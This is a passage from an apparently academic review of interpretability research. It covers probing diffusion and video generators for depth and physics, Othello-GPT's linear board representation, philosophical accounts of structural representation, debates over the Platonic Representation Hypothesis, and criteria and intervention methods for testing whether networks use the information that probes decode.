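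The researchers next changed the scene, for example by replacing the ball with a soda can, and readjusted only the scale and offset of each probe. The median share of variance explained fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan 2.1, from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, and from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that transfer and steering distinguish these models, while good decoding on familiar scenes does not.

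Their steering experiment was much narrower than their decoding experiments. They chose random seeds for which the generated ball rolled left, then pushed the activations towards "right" during the early, noisy part of generation. This reversed the ball in some runs of all three models, more often than writing "right" in the prompt did. Pushing towards "left" never made the ball roll right. They didn't manage to steer speed, gravity or any other quantity. We therefore have evidence that the generators use the structure for rolling direction, but for gravity we only know that a probe can decode it.

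These comparisons also leave out something important. At every step, a diffusion model's output implies an estimate of the finished product. If x is the finished latent and ε is random noise, the noisy latent at step t is

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where αₜ is close to 0 when there is a lot of noise and close to 1 when there is little. Substituting the network's predicted noise ε̂ and solving for x gives the estimate:

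x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

The network's own estimate, x̂, can show a recognisable layout while xₜ still looks like static. A probe that finds depth early may therefore be detecting what is already visible in x̂. When Chen and colleagues compared their probe with MiDaS, they ran MiDaS on decoded versions of xₜ, so their result doesn't show that the probe found depth before it was visible in x̂.

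Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, made the missing comparison between hidden layers and the current estimate for models that turn a sentence into human movement. These models output the positions of a body's joints, so the physics of every estimate can be calculated exactly. Ghorbani was looking for hidden physical knowledge and at first seemed to find it. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on one model's best layer explained 84% of the variance in how well balanced the final movement would be. Balance calculated directly from the current estimate explained 78%, and a linear probe on the estimate explained 72%.

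The advantage vanished when Ghorbani allowed nonlinear probes and tuned them equally carefully for the estimate and the layer. The estimate then explained 89% and the layer 86%, and the two together still explained 89%. As a check, Ghorbani planted a faint artificial signal in the layer, and the method detected it.

The speed at which a jumping body falls was an exception. Adding a layer to the estimate raised the explained variance from 35% to 43%. This gain shrank to less than two percentage points by 60% of the way through generation, as the estimate caught up. In a model with a different design, the gain was smaller and disappeared in one of two repeat analyses. So for a limited time, the layers of at least one generator contain information about the result that the current estimate doesn't show. Ghorbani did not test whether the generator uses this information.

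The same paper qualifies the claim that the latents of video generators contain no sign of physical plausibility, by showing that the information was there but not in a form that a linear probe could read directly. Ghorbani calculated how much each part of the latents changed from one frame to the next in 360 test videos, ignoring the direction of the change. With this step added, a linear probe picked the possible video from a matched pair about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for the best purely linear readout.

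### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a simpler case because the apparent content of its hidden layers can be checked against a definite fact, the state of the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue lists of moves with legal ones. Its training data contained only the names of squares, with no rules or boards.

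Nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board from information about the moves, so it was unclear whether the network represented the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier researchers had trained their linear probes with the wrong labels. The new probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly at three of the eight layers, numbered from 0.

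| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The difference arises because a disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. If the network codes discs as "mine" or "yours", colour is therefore an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can compute. A probe that found the empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would score roughly 75%. The network had a linear code for whose disc was on each square, rather than for the disc's colour, which the researchers had first looked for.

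To test whether the network uses this structure, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a chosen square to the activations at every layer. They then compared the N moves that would be legal on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the added direction to 0.10 with it. When they removed a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The original study had achieved a similar effect by a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game could reach, which makes it unlikely that the network was only matching remembered positions.

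Later work mostly supports this picture. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version of the network. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), research on the network has converged on a two-step account, in which the network first updates the board state and then computes the legal moves from it.

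Nanda and colleagues found an exception to that order. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough to find the legal moves. Edits to the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network seems to use the board alongside one or more shortcuts.

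The edits also had to cover several layers. Li and colleagues compare the layers to scratch paper on which the network gradually works out the board, using the finished parts as it goes. Even when the board can be read well from a single layer, controlling it may require changes at several.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two games at once, standard Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear, and the starting position and legal moves also differ. The networks mostly used the same code for the board in both games. A direction such as "this square is mine", found with a probe for standard Othello, could change the predicted moves in the other game nearly as well as that game's own direction. In a third pair of games, the rules were the same but the names of the squares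 were scrambled. The two sets of directions seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. Rotating one set to fit the other, with a separate rotation for each layer, raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions.

Some sequences of moves are legal in two of these games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that tracks which game is being played. Steering it changed which rules the network applied to such a sequence, while a comparable control edit did not. So whether "this square is mine" is true depends on the game as well as the moves, even though much the same direction corresponds to that claim in both games.

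### Of what is the depth map a map?

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that, for any one version of Othello, the moves and rules together determine a single board at each step. If the structure in Othello-GPT marks an occupied square as empty, it is wrong, whatever the network then predicts. Structure in Stable Diffusion cannot be wrong in this way, because no scene exists before the network generates the picture. The prompt and starting noise lead to one particular picture, but only through the network's own processing.

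The depth structure might still have content in at least three ways, which the table illustrates with a chair and a wall.

| What the structure does | Content | If the picture has the wall nearer | Result that would favour this answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describes the picture being made | The chair in this picture is nearer than the wall | The structure is wrong | If something else changes the picture, the structure changes to match |
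| Instructs later layers | Make the chair nearer than the wall | Later layers failed to carry out the instruction | If the structure and the picture disagree, later processing changes the picture |
| Describes scenes like those in the training data | In rooms like this, chairs are nearer than walls | The picture is unusual | The structure depends on the prompt, stays the same across seeds and drifts towards common layouts |

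The same pattern could describe or instruct, so the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a receipt and a shopping list may contain exactly the same words, but a receipt that doesn't match what's in the bag is wrong, whereas a mismatch with the list means the shopper made a mistake.

When researchers edit the depth structure in Stable Diffusion, the finished picture tends to have the new layout. This is good evidence that the structure works as an instruction, at least in the early steps, because the edited structure ends up true. A change in output alone would not show this, since editing a description can also change what a system does. Tampering with a thermometer can turn the heating on, even though the thermometer only measures the temperature. Similarly, editing Othello-GPT's board changes its predictions, but the moves already played stay the same, so the edited board is a false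 description of the game.

However, Chen and colleagues found that edits in later steps could not effectively move the foreground object, although the probe was at least as accurate by then. A structure that is easy to decode but has no such effect looks more like a description of a picture that is already settled. Another possible explanation is that little noise remains at that stage, so the network can no longer move a large object in response to an edit.

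Zhan and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for description, although they were not designed for this purpose. The researchers gave the network noisy photographs with an empty prompt, and its activations still reflected the layout of each photograph, even though no instructions from the network had produced that layout. Kneifl and colleagues' videos similarly came from a simulator rather than from the network. These structures therefore respond to what is in the input, whatever else they do during generation.

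Ghorbani's comparison bears on whether the structure describes the picture as it stands or as it will be. The layers held no useful information about balance beyond what was in the current estimate. This is equally consistent with the layers describing the estimate and with their instructing the final layers that produce it. The result for rate of fall is more informative, because for a while the layers held information about it that the estimate did not yet contain. This suggests a forecast or a plan. Intervening on that structure could help distinguish the two. Changing a plan should change how fast the finished body falls, whereas changing a forecast that nothing downstream relies on would have no effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a clearer case of planning, in which a language model represents a goal state in advance and uses it to shape the output leading up to it.

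The idea that the structure describes typical training scenes fits the very start of generation best. In Ghorbani's example of a jump, the first estimate was a crouching, average pose, and the particular jump was in place a fifth of the way through generation. After that, the idea looks weak. The layers' extra information about the rate of fall remained when Ghorbani compared only movements generated from the same prompt at the same moment, so it concerned a particular jump rather than jumps in general. Chen and colleagues' foreground probe likewise picked out limbs and chair legs, whose positions the prompt would rarely specify. But they never generated several pictures from one prompt, which would have tested the idea directly.

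Another useful test would be to edit the depth structure into an arrangement that rarely or never occurs in photographs. The original Othello-GPT experiments did the equivalent with boards that no legal game could reach, and the network's predictions followed the edit. When Chen and colleagues inserted objects at new depths, they shrank them to keep the perspective correct, so they did not test edits that break it. If the network drew a distant object at full size, that would suggest that it treats the structure as an instruction. If it shrank the object or brought it closer, what it had learned about scenes in general would have overridden the edit.

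The evidence suggests that the role of the depth structure changes during generation. It controls the layout until the layout is settled, and it still matches the layout afterwards. It may therefore serve as an instruction early in the run and as a record later, as a builder's drawing does for each room before and after it is built.

The content we assign to a structure also affects what counts as a mistake. One of Ghorbani's prompts was for a person walking on a balance beam. The models generate bodies but no objects, and in nearly every sample the person walked through the air. Suppose a structure in the hidden layers correctly encodes the height of the feet. It is accurate as a description of the movement being generated, and it succeeded as an instruction because later layers produced that height. It may also match the training data, in which people walking on beams presumably had their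 feet off the floor. It is wrong only if its content is that a person could walk at that height with nothing underneath.

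## Resemblance between a network's structure and the world's

Calling the structure in Stable Diffusion a depth map suggests one account of how that structure gets its content. A street map represents a town partly because the layout of its lines matches the layout of the streets. According to the structural view of representation, a network's internal states can represent a domain in the same way, because relations among the states mirror relations among the things in the domain.

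The best-known candidate is in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region whose "place cells" each fire most when the rat is in a particular spot. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes how cells for adjacent places tend to excite one another, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat uses this network to find the shortest way to a goal before setting off.

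### When two structures match

Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, uses a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Take some vehicles with a relation V among them, and some things in the world with a relation H among them. The two structures correspond if there is a function f that assigns each vehicle to a thing, leaves no thing out, and satisfies this condition for every pair of vehicles:

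V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Suppose, for example, that a language model has one activation for each of five cities, and that these are the distances between the activations:

| | London | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 3.4 | | | |
| Berlin | 9.3 | 8.8 | | |
| Rome | 14.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 | |
| Madrid | 12.6 | 10.5 | 18.7 | 13.6 |

These are also roughly the distances between the cities, in hundreds of kilometres. Let f assign each activation to its city, let V be "less than 10 apart", and let H be "less than 1,000 km apart". V holds between the activations for London and Paris, Paris and Berlin, and London and Berlin. H holds between exactly the same pairs of cities. The match holds for any other cut-off, so the activations mirror the whole pattern of distances. They don't have to look like a map, and could be spread over thousands of dimensions.

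### Why a match is not enough

One objection is that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not.

1. Suppose that one structure represents another whenever the two match.
2. A one-to-one match works in both directions. If f pairs activations with cities, its inverse pairs cities with activations and preserves the same relations.
3. The cities of Europe would then represent the language model's activations.
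4. They don't, so a match is not sufficient for representation.

A defender of the structural view can reply that something other than resemblance supplies the direction, such as somebody's use of the map to get around the town. *Scientific representation*, a paper about models in science, supports a similar distinction. Scientists often use a model's similarity to its target to draw conclusions about the target, but it doesn't follow that the similarity makes the model represent the target.

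A more damaging objection is that structural matches are easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

1. A structure is a pattern of relations among the members of a set.
2. In logic, any collection of pairs counts as a relation.
3. We can collect pairs from a set in any way we like.
4. Any set of the right size therefore has a relation with whatever structure we want.

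Saying that a set has a certain structure then tells us only how many members it has. The five cities form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns in which a relation such as "less than 1,000 km apart" could hold among them. Any five coins have all 1,024 patterns. To get the cities' pattern, we can name each coin after a city and call two coins "linked" if their cities are less than 1,000 km apart. We could do the same with five activations from an untrained network.

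The obvious repair is to count only relations that we haven't made up for the purpose, such as distance in activation space. Li and colleagues impose a similar restriction when they require the readout of a world model to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. This excludes the coins but still allows coincidental matches. Williams imagines that distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Distance is an ordinary relation, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids.

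### Structure that a system exploits

Shea replies in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a match can help to fix content only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this into two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. Slight differences in colour among neurons may match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the match must help to explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. The frog's brain might well respond to distances among its patterns of activity, but the match between those distances and the asteroids doesn't help the frog to catch flies.

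Artiga tests the second condition with a method from earlier work, which is to make the match worse, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system does worse. Some crickets have cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster when ultrasound is present, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation between the cell's two states matches the relation between the two kinds of sound, and the cricket uses the cell. Some critics conclude that even simple detectors are structural representations, which would make the category uselessly broad. Artiga replies that the cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times faster instead of 50, the cricket would escape just as often.

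A layout can resemble a map even if the system doesn't use the resemblance. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, possibly because short connections use less energy. If that is the only reason, moving the cells while keeping their connections would leave vision unchanged. Orderly geometry in a network's activations could likewise be a by-product of training that later layers don't use.

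In the cities example, the test would distinguish two ways of answering questions about distance. A model might compare the activations for two cities, or it might use each city's activation only to look up stored answers. If we moved Berlin's activation a little closer to Madrid's, the first model's answers about Berlin would all shift to fit the new position. The second model's answers would either stay the same or fail in ways unrelated to that position.

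Philosophers disagree about whether resemblance still explains anything once exploitation is required. Artiga points out that even simple learning can meet this requirement. Bees that associate yellow with nectar have a strong connection between two internal states, which matches a real causal link between yellow flowers and nectar. Bees that learned to look for pink because a child had painted the flowers would do worse once the paint was gone. Stricter definitions exclude such cases by adding conditions, for example that some component responds to the relation, or that the system can use the structure when the thing represented is absent. Artiga suspects that these conditions, rather than the resemblance, then provide the explanation.

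This is a good reason to doubt that resemblance turns a mechanism into a representation, but resemblance can still explain why the mechanism works, including in new cases. Of the countless matches between the network's structure and the world's, the one that matters is the one the network exploits. A model that compares its activations for two cities could give the distance between them even if they never appeared together in its training text, while a model that stores a separate answer for each pair could not.

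There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between their activations. Williams discusses a study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick of models that answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the models add a vector that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing other countries, it tended to produce their capitals, such as Beijing for China. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only moved the right city up the model's ranking. Williams cautiously suggests that models may compute the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". If so, the relation between activations would be a cause of the answer.

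Showing that a match with the world explains a model's success is harder when the model handles only text. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models' activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities people see among colours. But the way people write about colours may mirror those similarities too. In that case, the models could be using a match with patterns in text, and their match with the colours would be a side effect.

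Williams separates the two explanations by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that most people haven't heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" matches the text but not the world. It succeeds if its task is to predict the next word but fails if its task is to name capitals. The structural view therefore depends on first deciding what the system's task is, which is a question that theories tying content to function are meant to settle.

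### Comparing patterns of similarity

Researchers often measure structural matches with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. They present the same items to two systems, measure the distance between each system's responses to every pair of items, and correlate the two sets of distances, usually by rank. They don't need to match individual neurons, so they can compare a network with a brain or with another network.

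The ten distances computed from the city activations have a rank correlation of 1 with the real distances. If the activations for Rome and Berlin were swapped, the correlation would fall to 0.41. The correlation measures how well the distances match, but it doesn't show whether any later part of the network uses that match.

Kernel alignment is a closely related method. A kernel is a table of similarities K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, where f(x) is the activation for item x and the angle brackets denote the inner product, calculated in the same way as a projection. Researchers compute one kernel for each model and then compare the two. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first adjusts each table so that its rows and columns average zero, and then measures the angle between the tables:

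CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the table. For each item, it takes the k most similar items in each model and finds the fraction that the models share, then averages over all items. With k = 1, swapping the activations for Rome and Berlin leaves the overlap with the real map perfect, because Paris is still the nearest neighbour of every other city and London is still the nearest to Paris. The rank correlation, however, falls to 0.41.

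### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the reality that produces them.

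Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the activations of those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the activations of those that did badly. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more often captions that were nearest neighbours in its activations belonged to pictures that were nearest neighbours in a vision model's. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer solutions remain as models take on more tasks, that larger models are better at finding them, and that training favours the simplest.

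They also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world.

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events.
2. Each event produces exactly one picture and one text, and each picture or text could come from only one event.
3. A contrastive learner, which is trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time, does best when the inner product of their activations equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI), plus a constant. PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance.
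4. By step 2, two pictures have the same PMI as the events behind them, and so do the two corresponding texts.
5. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only texts therefore arrive at the same kernel.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false for real pictures and texts. One picture can fit many captions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the amount of information shared by two kinds of data to limit how closely models trained on them can align. In their experiments, the overlap between language and vision models rose only to 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether this score indicates weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

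### How much alignment is left after correcting for chance

Two unrelated models can have a CKA score well above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why this chance score rises with model size. Larger models have wider layers, and activations with more dimensions have more ways to be similar by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, so having more pairs raises that score by chance alone.

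The first problem affects nearest-neighbour overlap much less. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, however wide the models are. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 picture–caption pairs, that is about 0.01. The CKA expected by chance grows with the effective number of dimensions each model uses. If both use 100, it is about 0.10 on the same data.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that pictures were paired with the wrong text, and again finding the best score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times and took a high percentile of these scores as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, an original score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

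Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items are close together, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that shared the whole geometry would also share neighbourhoods.

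Even the agreement on neighbourhoods is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car, but among millions of items the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well on the larger collections, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection cannot be the whole explanation.

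Koepke and colleagues also tested whether captions leave out too much. Longer captions improved the match between vision and language models, but only up to 100–250 words. The match then levelled off at 83–92% of that between two vision models on CKA, and at 51–58% on RSA, which is more sensitive to fine distinctions. Both kinds of model seem to encode fine detail consistently but organise it differently.

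*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) partly defends the hypothesis. It argues that Gröger and colleagues made two comparisons at once, between local and global structure and between relations and exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Agreement on these links remained after calibration and generally rose with model capability. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, the trend flattened.

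This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the table of cities, all four links in the tree are of this kind. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models also connected an item to its nearest neighbour.

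Shi and colleagues still think global convergence is an open question, because the calibration may subtract too much. Its threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that matches best. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families they studied.

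However, their results do little to support the hypothesis. The LLaMA-1 trend rests on three model sizes. In another model family, normalising the activations differently changed the correlation at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap. If this choice can reverse a trend, the trend is poor evidence of how models are developing.

### What aligned models represent

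Landau and Keren argue that even if models converged completely, we still wouldn't know what they represent, because kernel alignment compares models with one another and doesn't determine what any of them represents. An internal state that occurs with dogs may also occur with dog-like outlines, or with horses in bad light, and finding the same pattern of similarities in a second model doesn't show which of these the state represents. Models can also agree perfectly because they share the same errors about the world.

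Gröger and colleagues' findings concern a different problem, although Landau and Keren see them as a practical instance of this one. Gröger and colleagues corrected for accidental similarity between two models. This correction makes it more likely that a remaining match has a common cause, but that cause could be the world, the habits of people who take photographs and write captions, or similarities in how researchers build networks.

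Other critics object to the idea of a Platonic endpoint. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that Huh and colleagues treat the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation and so not something representations could converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) is more sympathetic to the hypothesis but notes that researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic object" is. Huh and colleagues give a specific candidate, the PMI kernel, but present it as only one possibility. Landau and Keren allow a modest reading of this kind, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but they reject the further claim that models converge on the structure of reality itself.

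The best support for a stronger claim may come from experiments in which one network uses another's activations. Huh and colleagues cite work showing that a single linear map can connect a vision model to a language model, which can then describe pictures and answer questions about them. The language model is a downstream system that uses the structure, as Shea's account requires. However, researchers have to train the linear map, so it may translate between two different arrangements instead of revealing a common one. Captioning still provides a standard of success that kernel alignment lacks. A caption that mentions a dog is wrong if the picture shows a horse, whereas two models can be perfectly aligned even if both confuse horses with dogs.

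## Use of the information by later layers

A structure can match the world closely, and a probe can decode it perfectly, even if no later layer uses it. To test whether a network uses information, researchers change its activations during a run and measure the effect on the output. This is difficult because one activation carries information about many properties, and information about one property is often in several places. An intervention aimed at one property can miss the copy that the network uses, or damage something else that the output depends on.

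### Harding's Use criterion

The second of Harding's three criteria requires the system to perform its task using the information its activations carry about a property Z. Harding turns this into the counterfactual that the output would get worse if we reduced the information about Z in an activation and left the activation otherwise unchanged.

Testing this requires a measure of the information in a single activation h(s). Harding defines it relative to a probe g, which turns the activation into a probability for each label. The lower the entropy H(g(h(s))) of those probabilities, the more information the activation carries relative to that probe. The measure depends only on the probe's confidence, whether or not the probe is right. An intervention a, which replaces h(s) with a(h(s)), must then meet two conditions.

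1. **Ablate condition.** The intervention makes probes for Z less certain: H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))). This must hold for every successful probe that is a plausible proxy for how the downstream system decodes Z.
2. **Control condition.** For every other property Y, the successful and plausible probes give nearly the same probabilities as before: KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0.

The system uses the information about Z on input s if and only if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the system's output worse by the task's measure.

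The control condition guards against false positives. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the two words become about equally probable. BERT seems to have been using that information, but if the intervention also damaged what BERT encodes about sentence structure, the probabilities may have changed because BERT could no longer identify the subject.

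The ablate condition covers every plausible proxy to avoid false negatives. If the intervention misses the format that the later layers read, the output will stay the same even though those layers use the information.

Researchers don't yet have a settled way to decide which probes are plausible proxies for the later layers. They know every multiplication that these layers perform, but not which ones amount to reading whether a noun is singular. Real downstream systems handle many properties at once and have no separate step that produces an answer about one property, which researchers could then change directly. The architecture narrows the choice of probes somewhat, since a linear downstream system calls for linear probes. Harding also suggests preferring the simplest probes at any given level of success. Researchers can train several different probes and treat them as a sample of the plausible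 proxies. If the set is too narrow, they may miss the format the network reads, while a set that is too broad forces them to remove information the network could never have read, which makes it harder to leave other properties unchanged.

### Two copies of one number

To illustrate these conditions, suppose an activation has two entries that both hold Z, which is either 1 or −1, so h = (Z, Z). The next layer outputs the first entry and ignores the second. Jiang (2026) uses almost the same example in *Refit the Probe* to criticise a common experiment.

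| Intervention | New activation | Can a new probe read Z? | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (Z, Z) | Yes | Z |
| Set the second entry to 0 | (Z, 0) | Yes | Z |
| Set the first entry to 0 | (0, Z) | Yes | 0 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No | 0 |

A probe on the second entry is always right, yet setting that entry to zero changes nothing, because the network uses the other copy of Z. Harding's ablate condition rules out inferring from this that the network doesn't use Z, since a probe on the first entry is as confident after the intervention as before.

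To remove the direction (1, 1), we scale it to length 1 and subtract the activation's projection onto it, which leaves (0, 0). This destroys the output, and no probe can now read Z, so the experiment meets the Use criterion. But the network never uses the second entry, which makes up half of that direction. The experiment shows that the network uses information about Z somewhere in this activation, but it doesn't show that (1, 1) is the vehicle, and the first entry alone is a better candidate.

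### Ablation, concept removal, patching and steering

Researchers intervene in four main ways. In ablation, they set a neuron, a direction or a larger component to zero or to its average value. To ablate a direction d of length 1, they replace h with h − (h·d)d.

Linear concept removal repeats this step. Researchers fit a probe, remove its direction, and fit a new probe to what remains, until no linear probe does better than chance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) combined this kind of removal with measurements of the model's behaviour and found that a property can be easy to probe without being important for the model's main task.

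Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save one component's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries something that matters for recalling the location. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation, and researchers often scale the vector up until the output changes.

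| Method | If the output changes | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablating one direction | Something downstream depends on that direction | The network may read another copy |
| Linear concept removal | The network needs something in the removed subspace | No linearly readable copy in that layer was necessary |
| Activation patching | The patched part carries a difference that can alter the answer | Other parts may carry the same information |
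| Steering | Later layers can respond to that direction | They may ignore it, or the push may be too small |

Patching between two inputs that differ only in Z can meet Harding's conditions, but Harding warns that it does so only if the network encoded Z correctly for the source input and encoded all other properties the same way for both inputs. Pairs that differ in just one respect are also hard to find outside simple templates.

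### Properties that a probe can read and the network ignores

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. This kind of network divides a picture into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus an extra vector, the CLS token, where it gathers information for its answer.

In the final layers, linear probes read the total count from the vector of a patch containing an object with more than 90% accuracy, but copying such a vector from a picture with a different count no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes read the count from these vectors poorly, but copying a patch's vector from a picture with two objects to the same patch in a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probes also read the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy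 in the middle layers, but copying the token from another picture changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the network may still be writing new information into the CLS token in the middle layers, which would explain why changing it there has no effect.

The experiments patched only one or a few objects at a time, so the count might still matter in the final layers if many patches carried the same wrong count. In the middle layers, copying the vector of a rectangle from a picture with three objects into a picture of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The vector clearly affects the count, but it doesn't simply give later layers the number of objects.

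A single probe can also combine information that a model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those to which the model's behaviour was most sensitive. Ablating directions that belonged to both groups flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of directions from the probe-aligned group alone and 1% for random directions. Ablating the directions that belonged only to the probe-aligned group did change the probe's classifications.

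Even when a network uses a property, the layer where a probe decodes it most accurately may be a poor place to intervene. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, to track how deeply brackets were nested. The probe was most accurate in the last of the twelve layers, at 98.8%, but ablating the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it reduced the model's performance by 30 percentage points.

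### Removing too little or too much

Many apparent cases of disuse come from ablating a single direction. Jiang tested this on small models that tracked parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd, and on models that combined rearrangements of three objects. Ablating the probe's direction reduced their performance by at most 4.9%, but it did not remove the information, so the small drop does not show that the models hardly used it. A new probe fitted after the ablation did as well as the original. For one parity model, the accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

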